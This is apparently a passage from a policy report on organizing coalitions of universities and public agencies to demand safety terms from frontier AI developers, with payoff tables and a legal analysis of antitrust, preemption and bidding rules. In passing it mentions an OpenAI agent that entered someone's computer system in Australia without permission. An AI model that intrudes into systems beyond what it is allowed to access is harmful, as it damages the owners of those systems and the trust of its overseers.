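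Kuehnert and colleagues see the form as the start of a conversation, in which an agency follows up an answer that lacks detail with better questions. One official said a vendor had been candid because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha.'" On this view, a clause full of penalties would make vendors more legally cautious and less honest in their answers. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* similarly warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even the strictest contract does not guarantee safety.

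Trust works less well when many buyers set a condition together. A city can build a relationship with a permit software firm that badly wants its business, but a hundred universities can't each do that with OpenAI, whose staff would have little time for most of them. The buyers need a few promises that an outsider can check without being on good terms with the company. They can leave room for candor by penalizing only silence and late notices, as the sample clause mostly does. Someone at the coalition also has to read each notice promptly and ask about whatever is missing, because a developer whose notices get no reply will put less into later ones.

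## Bringing buyers together and keeping them together

Suppose fifty universities each buy 10,000 ChatGPT seats at $144 a year, the price UC Davis now pays, rather than the $240 it paid before. Each spends $1.44 million and saves $960,000 through the discount. All fifty would like prompt notice of serious incidents. Each values the notices at $100,000 a year and would spend $20,000 a year in staff time to get them. (Both figures are invented.)

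The developer can easily refuse one university. On the earlier assumptions about lost business and profit margin, that would cost it about $570,000, far less than the $6 million it would spend on providing notices. Refusing all fifty would cost $28.5 million. Eleven universities would be enough to change the developer's mind, but none of them knows that or knows what the others will do.

Now suppose the developer withdraws the discount from any university whose demand it refuses. The table shows what one university gains or loses in a year.

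| | Too few others insist | Enough others insist |
|---|---|---|
| It insists | Loses $980,000 | Gains $80,000 |
| It stays quiet | No change | No change |

Insisting on the notices would be worth the risk to a university only if it were more than 92 percent sure that the others would insist too. All fifty universities could therefore want the notices and still not insist on them, because each is waiting for the others.

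The risk of losing its discount is a university's main reason not to join. If the developer would do no more than say no, a university would lose only staff time when a request failed, and a 20 percent chance of success would be enough to justify joining. Campaigners might therefore ask universities to make a joint request before asking any of them to threaten to leave.

Some conditions are harder to organize buyers around than notices, which go only to the buyers that asked for them. If a condition made the developer secure its models better, universities that hadn't asked for it would benefit too. Each university would then have a reason to leave the work to the others, even if it were sure they would succeed.

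### Four ways to act together

A conditional pledge addresses the fear of acting alone. Each university promises to insist on the condition, but the promise binds nobody until a stated number have signed. US states have tried this with the National Popular Vote compact, whose members will give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once they together control a majority of electors. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and the compact has still not taken effect. A pledge among AI buyers would need a deadline, or it could remain short of signatures for years while its supporters moved to other jobs.

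The coalition would also need to recruit extra members in case some back out. Only 46 percent of the cities that signed C40's bus pledge kept it, and at that rate a coalition would need 24 signatures to end up with eleven universities. It would be better to measure the coalition by how much its members spend than by how many sign, since Cal State alone spends as much as nine of the universities in the example. A harder problem is that members' contracts end at different times, sometimes years apart, so a developer would risk losing only part of the coalition's money in any one year.

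A shared template requires much less of buyers. Lawyers write the clause once, and each institution decides separately whether to use it. The developer's lawyers also have only one text to review, which makes agreeing cheaper. But buyers can't tell from a template whether anyone else will insist on the clause, and they can drop the difficult parts. Gehami and colleagues even invited agencies to "borrow, edit, and adopt" the GovAI Coalition's templates.

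With a cooperative contract, only the lead buyer has to win the condition, and later buyers get it by default. E&I Cooperative Services, a purchasing cooperative for US education, already has a possible contract for this, a generative AI agreement with the reseller DLT Solutions dated January 1, 2026. Its *Master Agreement* (2026) applies the listed discounts to every member's purchases, and the terms continue to cover a member's order after the main agreement ends. A safety term in such a contract would last as long as the other terms, if DLT could get the developers to agree to it.

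A purchasing consortium negotiates for all its members at once, so the developer can't single out one university to punish. *Global Higher Education LLM Landscape* (Bacsich, 2026), a survey compiled with an AI tool, reports that Italy's conference of university rectors signed a ChatGPT Edu contract for all the country's public universities in July 2025. A consortium can also hold out for a long time. In 2019 the University of California let its subscriptions to the publisher Elsevier's journals lapse on all ten campuses. It went two years without a new contract before getting a deal that made its researchers' articles free to read. In the meantime, its researchers could get many Elsevier articles elsewhere. To hold out that long, an AI coalition would need a rival model that did the same job.

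Buyers that negotiate together do not necessarily raise safety. No report of the system-wide deals at Cal State or the University of California mentions a safety condition.

### Consortia that already buy AI

Internet2, a nonprofit technology organization that US universities run, negotiates contracts through its NET+ program. One of its AI products is Portkey, a gateway that connects users to many developers' models. Internet2 says universities chose Portkey through a competitive process, reviewed it and negotiated the terms. The advertised features, such as budget controls, logging and filters on what users type, all concern the product. But a gateway could also help a safety coalition, because a university that reaches every model through Portkey can switch developers with little reprogramming, which makes its threat to leave more believable.

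*Catching Up on the Cloud* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that NET+ had also begun to evaluate Claude for Education by early 2026. Such a review is a good place to ask about safety, because a few universities examine the service on behalf of many. When the reviewers ask how the developer stores student records, they could also ask how it isolates experimental models.

Somebody would have to persuade the reviewers that this was their business. In a Lehigh University case study from Internet2 (2025), a university official named Monek said that buying AI was "always going to be about price, but also security", and by security he meant protecting data. Universities may have more bargaining power than they use. DLT Solutions' *Internet2 AWS* claims that the NET+ contract improves on the standard terms of Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that also sells access to frontier models. DLT Solutions is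 a reseller advertising the contract, but if the claim is right, a consortium has already gotten a very large supplier to change its terms.

Many universities arranged their own AI services instead of waiting for a consortium. The Coalition for Networked Information (CNI) describes institutions hurrying to replace consumer chatbots that gave them little privacy or control. Some negotiated enterprise agreements, and others set up their own language models. A campus with its own contract has little reason to join a consortium's contract until its own ends.

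Jisc does similar work for British universities. NASPO ValuePoint runs cooperative contracts for US states. One state usually leads the tender, and the others sign an addendum that can include their own terms. A state could therefore put a safety condition in its addendum without persuading the others, but it would then be bargaining alone.

None of these organizations is known to set conditions on how a developer trains, tests or secures its models. An unpublicized contract attachment could still contain such a condition, so campaigners should read the full contracts before asking for a new term.

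### The GovAI Coalition

The GovAI Coalition is the closest public agencies have come to a buyers' coalition on AI. According to the coalition's 2023 meeting slides, *Government AI Coalition*, other governments told San José's privacy staff that vendors were reluctant to answer their questions too, and about 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023. A month later the coalition had over 100 agencies serving roughly 30 percent of the US population. "Together we have leverage," organizers told members in the slides. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). But these figures don't measure how much the agencies spend on a developer's models, which the developer would want to know.

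Under the GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition*, government staff can sit on the board and chair committees, and universities and nonprofits can co-chair committees. Companies can join in most activities, but not those that may involve procurement, a rule meant to protect them from disqualification in later tenders. The coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* opens the Procurement Committee only to governments and civil society, so an AI safety group could attend but OpenAI could not. The group would have to join as an organization, because the coalition's 2024 answers to members' questions defined civil society as advocacy organizations and nonprofits, not citizens acting on their own.

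Only an agency that formally joins gets a vote on the coalition's leadership. A city employee can join as an individual, but that does not give the city a vote. In the joining letter that Gehami and colleagues drafted, the agency keeps "complete authority to adopt or not adopt" anything the coalition produces and promises only to credit whatever it uses. A note in the draft allows an agency to replace "join" with a softer word, such as "align".

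The coalition treated its AI FactSheet the same way. Under the plan in the 2023 slides, a majority of the members present would approve the form, and the coalition would publicly tell vendors to expect it. Each agency could then decide whether to adopt it, and none would have promised to refuse a vendor that ignored it. These easy terms probably help explain why the coalition grew from 50 agencies to 900 in two and a half years. The Worker Rights Consortium, which makes every member adopt a code of conduct, had about 181 members after a decade.

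The GovAI Coalition is leaving San José's city government. On April 7, 2026, the city council voted unanimously to turn it into a nonprofit, a process expected to take about nine months, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. Government officials will still make up the board, but no city will have a reserved seat. They will serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their agencies, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*.

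### Joining GovAI or starting a new body

Campaigners could propose adding a frontier safety term to work GovAI already has under way. According to Government Technology's program for the *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026*, attendees at the December event will get a draft framework for governing AI agents, which covers procurement and cybersecurity, and documents on buying generative AI cooperatively. A term requiring notice when a model enters someone's computer system without permission would fit in either. Public agencies have a direct interest in getting that notice, because they run the kind of system that an OpenAI agent entered in Australia.

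GovAI's members also include Sourcewell and the Texas Department of Information Resources, which negotiate cooperative contracts that other public bodies use. Persuading one of them could put the term in front of many more buyers than persuading a city. Members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025, according to the GovAI Coalition (2025), and the coalition shares contracts through an online hub.

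The main argument against GovAI is that its members would be free to ignore the term. Its leaders might also not want it. The coalition exists to help governments use AI, and it boasted in early slides of members "across party lines", so a clause about catastrophic risk could look like taking sides. Few universities belong, though universities have the direct contracts with developers that most cities lack. GovAI's experience is also with a different kind of vendor. The first companies that Gehami and colleagues celebrated for "practicing transparency" included BuildCheck AI and Citibot, which had more to gain from pleasing cities than frontier AI developers do.

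A new body could admit only institutions that adopted the condition. It could bring together universities, cities and large employers, and appoint one auditor for all of them. But it would start with no members and no reputation. A purchasing officer who would take a call from San José's technology chief might not take one from a new organization with activist founders. It would also need money. Fifty members each paying $20,000 a year would raise $1 million, about half the Worker Rights Consortium's budget.

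The Pro-Human AI Coalition could perhaps help with money or staff. It brings together more than 50 organizations and lists "catalyzing demand" for better AI among its aims. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is one of its co-founders. Its members come from technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research, so it would still have to recruit the buyers. A public university might also hesitate to join a group that attacks "Big AI" on its website.

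GovAI seems the better place to propose incident notices, which are a small burden on developers and become more useful as more buyers adopt them. Proposing them there would take a few months' work and would also show whether purchasing staff want such terms. A dated safety framework and a yearly audit need buyers who will refuse any developer that won't agree to them, and GovAI does not ask its members to do that. Those two terms would probably require a new body, which could begin with a conditional pledge among universities.

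### How coalitions come apart

The leaders of a coalition can gain members by asking less of them. A reluctant university might sign if the condition said "prompt" rather than "72 hours", and organizers have a reason to accept the change because they announce how many members they have. But a coalition doesn't need everyone. In the example, 39 of the 50 universities could leave, and losing the business of the remaining 11 would still cost the developer more than providing the notices. Founders could fix a minimum text at the start and let members add to it but not remove anything. They would lose some members, but mostly ones that would not have insisted on the condition anyway.

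Developers could also offer members side deals. A university in the example gains $80,000 a year if the coalition wins, so an offer of slightly more than that, about $240,000 over three years, should tempt it to leave. Buying off all fifty members would cost the developer $12 million, twice the cost of the notices, but buying off a coalition of twenty would cost only $4.8 million, less than the notices. The coalition would therefore need more than 25 members, rather than eleven, for agreeing to be the developer's cheapest option. This is a good reason to set the threshold for a conditional pledge at about thirty.

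The real number could be higher, because developers can offer things that cost them less than they are worth to a university, such as free seats or staff training. Google already makes no-cost offers to universities through a program with Internet2, announced in October 2025 (Internet2, 2025). Internet2 reasonably defends the program as a way to help campuses that cannot spend millions on AI, but this also means the poorest members of a coalition would find a free offer hardest to refuse. Richer members could help by paying the poorer ones' dues and legal costs, though this would not make up for losing a large discount.

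Turnover is a slower threat. GovAI has relied on people whom Jonathan Behnke, a board member and San Diego's chief information officer, called "very dedicated volunteers" in San José Spotlight, and such people change jobs. Emily Royall led San Antonio's emerging technology division and served on GovAI's board. By the time of Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025*, she had moved to a nonprofit, Partners for Public Good. She moderated a session there on collaborative AI procurement, but she no longer worked for a city that could adopt a contract term.

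GovAI's joining letter partly guards against this by letting an agency name a job title as its representative, so that whoever holds the job next takes over. A safety coalition should do the same and ask each member to write the condition into its purchasing policy. Otherwise, when a new chief information officer arrives, nobody in the office may remember the pledge.

Money from vendors could weaken a coalition even if no members leave. As a nonprofit, GovAI plans to raise revenue from events, training and private-sector sponsorships, Macasero reports. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for its change from a city-run coalition to a nonprofit. Other foundations were interested but reluctant to give while a city ran it, according to San José Spotlight, so nonprofit status might make it less dependent on companies. Frontier AI developers already take part in its summits.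 In 2025 a Google salesperson joined an industry panel, and Anthropic's head of state and local government partnerships helped present a session on Deloitte's use of Claude.

A company that speaks at a summit has not necessarily paid for it, and there is no sign that any company has changed one of GovAI's templates. Companies also stay out of the Procurement Committee. But an executive director who needs sponsors for the next summit may not want to publish a contract term they dislike.

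A new coalition could refuse money from frontier AI developers and their resellers, as the Worker Rights Consortium does with apparel companies. It would then have to rely on grants and dues. Thirty members paying $20,000 a year each would raise $600,000 annually, enough for a few staff but not for a $2 million audit.

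## Legal limits on joint and public purchasing conditions

A conditional pledge assures each university that it won't have to face a developer alone. It is also an agreement among buyers about how to treat a supplier, so it is subject to American antitrust law. Public buyers face further limits from bidding law and from the federal government's power to override state rules. This section covers only general principles, and a coalition would need advice from its own lawyers before its members began comparing terms.

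### When an agreement among buyers restrains trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a university that decides on its own to stop buying from OpenAI, because the university has made no agreement. It also doesn't apply if a second university reads about that decision and independently does the same. The legal risk begins when the universities agree with each other to stop buying.

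Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without examining their effects. These include agreements among buyers to fix the price they will pay and some boycotts, especially where powerful firms cut a competitor off from something it needs. Judges weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking how much market power the parties have and whether the agreement helps competition enough to make up for any harm. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn a purchasing cooperative for expelling a member, because such cooperatives usually help small buyers cut their costs. Courts would probably treat a university consortium's safety term similarly. But these cases can take years, and a private plaintiff who wins collects three times its losses.

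Public safety is a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members because, it argued, low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was harmful. Many activists believe that competition between AI developers is harmful, but a coalition would have to argue in court that its condition makes competition work better.

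A political motive helps more, provided the boycotters aren't seeking money. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who had boycotted white merchants to win civil rights. In 1990 it refused to protect lawyers in Washington, DC, who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. A coalition that asked only for safety terms would be more like the Mississippi residents, though its members would be institutions with contracts rather than citizens. Bargaining for a discount in the same talks would make its position more like that of the lawyers.

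Campaigners are free to urge any number of buyers to adopt a condition. They take on more risk if they relay promises from one buyer to another. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Toys "R" Us had organized a boycott by getting toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, each on the understanding that the others would too. Toys "R" Us wanted to hurt its competitors, whereas an AI safety group sells nothing and so has no competitors to hurt. But a conditional pledge, which each university signs because the others will, has the same structure.

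### The Justice Department's letter of 2011

The most useful official guidance is the Justice Department's letter of December 16, 2011, on the Designated Suppliers Program, the plan to have college clothing made in factories that paid a living wage. The letter is a "business review", a statement of whether the department currently intends to sue, which a group can request if it is unsure whether its plan is legal. The department answered the formal request in one day, so the two sides had presumably settled the details beforehand.

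The request described a program with almost no cooperation among universities. The Worker Rights Consortium would write model licensing terms, inspect factories and publish the results, and approved clothing would carry a label. According to Baker & Miller, the consortium would instruct each university to negotiate with its brands independently. The universities and the consortium would take no joint action against a university that stayed out or a brand that refused the terms. Brands could appeal the consortium's findings to an expert panel but had no part in deciding the terms.

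Pozen replied that the department had no present intention to challenge the program. One reason was that the terms were optional for every university and brand, so they were unlikely to affect competition among universities for licensing deals. An AI coalition could make the same argument for a shared template that each buyer can adopt or ignore. The argument is weaker for a consortium contract, because its members bargain together, though they can usually still buy elsewhere. The 2011 letter offers the least protection for a conditional pledge, because the argument doesn't apply to it, even though such a pledge is the best way to overcome a university's fear of acting alone.

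Pozen also expected little effect on competition in clothing sales, because most universities licensed several brands and would still have plenty of others if one refused the terms. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so if three bid for a contract and one won't accept the condition, the buyer loses a third of its bidders. A small developer could also object that only its largest rivals can afford the staff to deal with an audit. The coalition could reduce this problem by setting conditions any developer can meet and by paying for the audit itself.

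The legal risk also depends on whether the buyers compete with one another. Universities and cities don't compete in selling anything made with AI, but banks do. If several large banks agreed on which AI suppliers to reject, competitors would be making a joint decision about an important input, and their discussions might reveal how each bank used it. The Justice Department dealt with a similar worry when Nike, Reebok and other apparel firms wrote a common labor code. *Response To Apparel Industry Partnership's Request For Business Review Letter* (Klien, 2000) describes how the department cleared only the drafting in 1996, on the understanding that the firms would avoid exchanging sensitive information. It cleared the finished code four years later, partly because no firm had to adopt it. Large employers could ask for a review in the same two stages.

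The factories in the Designated Suppliers Program would also have employed only a tiny share of the labor market. An AI coalition would probably be small too. A hundred contracts the size of Cal State's would come to about 1 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue. US antitrust agencies used to tell hospitals that joint purchasing was normally safe if it covered less than 35 percent of a product's sales and less than 20 percent of each competing member's revenue. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, but as a rough benchmark, a coalition would need about 2,900 contracts the size of Cal State's to reach 35 percent of the two developers' revenue. The coalition might not count as small if a court looked only at chatbots sold to universities, because a hundred large universities might make up a big share of that market.

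Finally, Pozen thought the program might increase competition, because buyers would have reliable information about how workers were treated. This reason applies at least as well to AI, because developers have little opportunity to compete on testing that buyers can't see, and an audit would give them more. The argument would be stronger if the coalition published the auditor's findings, as the apparel program would have done, instead of sharing them only with members.

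These reasons favor incident notices and audits over a condition that delays new models. Unlike a notice, a delay keeps a product that customers want off the market, which is the sort of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. A coalition that wanted every developer to wait the same month would face even more legal risk if it assured each one that the others would wait, because the developers would then be competitors restricting output together through the coalition. A law requiring the delay would avoid this problem.

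The letter offers limited assurance even to a coalition that copies the apparel program exactly, because it covers only that program, on the facts the consortium presented. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Challenge Worker Rights Consortium's Designated Suppliers Program* reserves the department's right to sue if the program turns out to harm competition. Such a letter also does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three asset managers had conspired to reduce coal production, partly through shared climate commitments. State officials who disliked an AI coalition could bring a similar suit.

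Antitrust law also restrains developers. Baker & Miller wrote that an agreement among brands to boycott participating universities would very likely be illegal and might be a crime. Developers that agreed among themselves to refuse a coalition's condition would run a similar risk, though each could still refuse on its own.

Public buyers have some protection from federal antitrust law that private universities and companies lack. The law doesn't apply to a state legislature's own policy, so a legislature could order its agencies to use a safety condition. A city is exempt only if it can show that it acted under a clear state policy, but local governments haven't been liable for federal antitrust damages since 1984.

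### When a public buyer becomes a regulator

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute can override, or "preempt", state and local rules. Courts relax this rule when a government acts as a market participant, buying things as a private customer would. But if the government uses purchasing conditions to control how companies behave in general, courts treat those conditions as regulation. Three unanimous Supreme Court judgments illustrate this distinction.

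In *Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. Wisconsin argued that it was merely choosing its suppliers, but conceded that it wanted to deter violations. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided how to punish those companies and that Wisconsin was adding its own penalty.

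In *Boston Harbor* (1993), by contrast, the Court allowed a Massachusetts agency that was cleaning up the harbor to require its contractors to accept a labor agreement that ruled out strikes for ten years. It did so because a private owner might well have wanted the same terms and because they applied to only one construction project.

*Crosby* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that generally barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Three months after the state passed it, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust or lift them. The Court held that the state law undermined the president's control over the sanctions and over diplomacy with Burma. It cited *Gould* in rejecting the argument that a state avoids preemption by acting through its spending.

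Lower courts have drawn a test from these cases. A federal appeals court asked two questions in a 1999 dispute over a Texas city's towing contract: whether the condition served the city's own interest in buying efficiently, and whether it was narrow enough to show that the city wasn't pursuing a general policy. A policy covering many purchases can sometimes pass, since another appeals court applied the market participant rule in 2007 to uphold California rules that made public agencies buy cleaner vehicles.

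Some parts of the sample clause on safety frameworks, incident notices and audits would be easier to defend than others. A public university has a direct interest in hearing within 72 hours that a developer's model has broken into someone's computers, because that developer's agents may be running on the university's own network. The promise to follow a safety framework is harder to defend because it covers models the university may never buy, which makes the condition look like regulation. If campaigners get a city council to state in its resolution that the condition is meant to slow OpenAI down, the company's lawyers will quote it, much as Wisconsin's stated aim counted against the state in *Gould*.

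Conditions about military work are even riskier. Some critics of Cal State's contract objected to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, but states may not discriminate against companies for dealing with the federal government. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against King County, Washington, which had tried to stop businesses at its airport from servicing deportation flights. The court rejected the argument that the county was only acting as a landlord. A private university could set such a condition, because preemption limits only governments.

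### Federal action on state AI laws

Preemption requires a federal law that a purchasing condition could conflict with. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI statute in early December 2026. The Trump administration has instead tried to discourage state AI laws through executive action.

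President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also called for a national framework that would override many state laws, though according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the framework would not propose overriding state rules on government procurement and use of AI. That exemption applies only to what the administration would ask of Congress, so the task force could still challenge a state purchasing law, and such a law could still cost a state its broadband money. A term in one university's contract is a less likely target because it isn't a law.

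Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. No court had decided whether Colorado's act was preempted. The state replaced it with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The threat of a lawsuit could similarly persuade a state to drop a purchasing condition that it might have successfully defended in court.

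The bill that matters most to buyers is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are almost exactly the subjects of the sample clause. But the bill expressly exempts state procurement, so a state that couldn't require audits by law might still require them as a customer. Lawyers would then argue over whether a condition covering all of a developer's models counts as procurement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, a threshold meant to capture the largest developers.

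On November 19 Trahan proposed a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January. This makes Trahan's version more likely to advance, but Democrats will still lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

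### Bidding rules

Many American public bodies must award contracts they put out to bid to the "lowest responsible bidder". A bidder is responsible if it has the money, skill and honesty to do the job, and its bid must also meet the published specifications. Suppose one developer offers a city a service for $1 million and a competitor offers an audited one for $1.1 million. The city must normally take the cheaper bid unless its specifications require an audit. If they do, the cheaper bid is ineligible, but the developer that made it can protest that the requirement has nothing to do with what the city is buying.

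Such protests sometimes succeed. New York City required its contractors to give employees' domestic partners the same benefits as spouses. In 2006 the state's highest court held that the requirement violated the state's bidding law, because the city was excluding capable bidders to advance a social policy. A city that wanted an AI audit would therefore do better to cite the security of its own data and the reliability of the service than catastrophic risk in general. Many public bodies are also allowed to buy technology on best overall value, which lets them score safety alongside price. If there is no tender, as with Cal State's first contract, the buyer can negotiate its conditions directly.

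European Union law is more explicit. Under the 2014 procurement directive, the criteria for awarding a contract and the conditions for carrying it out must relate to the contract's subject matter. They can cover how a supplier produces what the authority is buying, even if the production method doesn't change the finished product, so a European city can ask about conditions in the factory that made its computers. But the directive's preamble says authorities should not require bidders to have a particular corporate responsibility policy.

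A European university could thus probably require tests of the model it was buying, since training and testing are part of producing it. It would have more trouble requiring a framework that covers all of a developer's models, because a court might regard that as general company policy. Any incident notices it required would need to concern the purchased model or systems that share its safeguards.

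Requiring a minimum grade in the AI Safety Index would raise another problem. In 2012 the EU's top court ruled on a tender for coffee machines in which the Dutch province of North Holland had referred to two labels for organic and fair trade goods. The court accepted that a public buyer could take fair trade into account, but said the province should have listed the standards behind the labels so that other products could qualify. It also found a demand for "socially responsible business" too vague. A buyer should therefore list the safety practices it wants and accept any good proof of them.

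### Pressure in the other direction

Governments can also use contracts to weaken a developer's safeguards. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, GSA published a draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the federal government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The draft would also have banned refusals based on a developer's own policies, but it would not have required the developer to retrain its model.

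The same draft would have required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with any commercial or non-federal framework. A developer would have had to tell the federal government if it adjusted its model to satisfy a university coalition, and that requirement might have deterred it from making the adjustment.

Both industry and civil society groups objected. MacKenzie's *ARI warns GSA* lists the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, among the critics. GSA backed down in June and limited the government to uses within the scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the disclosure rule in the final clause covers only changes made for foreign governments. The clause still overrides a seller's commercial terms, according to Mondaq. Will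 reports that GSA plans a formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

GSA's clause governs the federal government's own purchases and doesn't cancel a university's contract with OpenAI, but the two could still conflict. If the safety framework attached to the university's contract promised that no customer could use a model for a certain purpose, and a federal agency later insisted on that use, the developer would have to break one of its contracts, probably the university's. A coalition could avoid this by limiting the attached promises to testing, security and reporting. It should also excuse a developer from giving notice of anything the government has classified.

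Some states restrict boycotts by their contractors. Dozens have laws or orders against boycotting Israel, and in 2021 Texas began requiring many of its contractors to certify that they don't boycott energy companies. Contractors have challenged such laws on free speech grounds. A federal appeals court upheld Arkansas's Israel law in 2022, but judges elsewhere had blocked similar ones.

None of these laws mentions AI developers, so they matter mainly as a model for future laws. The Texas law defined a boycott partly as refusing to deal with an energy company, without an ordinary business purpose, because the company wouldn't promise to exceed legal environmental standards. If a legislature replaced "energy" with "AI" and "environmental" with "safety", the definition would describe a coalition's joint condition quite accurately. A large employer in the coalition would then risk losing its sales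 to that state. The business-purpose exception gives such an employer another reason to present the condition as a way to manage ordinary supplier risk.

Since 2023, Florida has gone further by barring state and local agencies from considering a vendor's "social, political, or ideological interests" when awarding contracts. A developer's security testing doesn't obviously fit that description, but an opponent could argue that a clause written by an activist group does.

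### From the safest design to the riskiest

The table below ranks designs from the legally safest (1) to the riskiest, based on a judgment about US law. Risk rises as buyers commit more to one another, or as a public buyer sets conditions that extend beyond what it is buying.

| Rank | Design | Main legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One private university or company sets its own condition | Almost none, unless a state copies the anti-boycott laws |
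| 2 | Campaigners publish a clause and each buyer decides alone whether to use it | Low if buyers don't exchange promises; close to the program cleared in 2011 |
| 3 | A public buyer requires notices or tests for the models it buys | A bid protest from a losing developer |
| 4 | A consortium negotiates an optional contract with a safety term | Rule of reason, with more risk as its market share grows |
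| 5 | A public buyer sets conditions on all of a developer's models | Preemption under *Gould* if Congress acts; bidding law |
| 6 | Buyers pledge to refuse any developer that won't accept the condition | A claim that they organized a group boycott |
| 7 | A state bars purchases from developers because of their military or foreign business | *Crosby* and the ban on discriminating against federal contractors |
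| 8 | Competing employers jointly reject a developer, or a coalition arranges for developers to delay models together | A serious antitrust case, possibly criminal for the developers |
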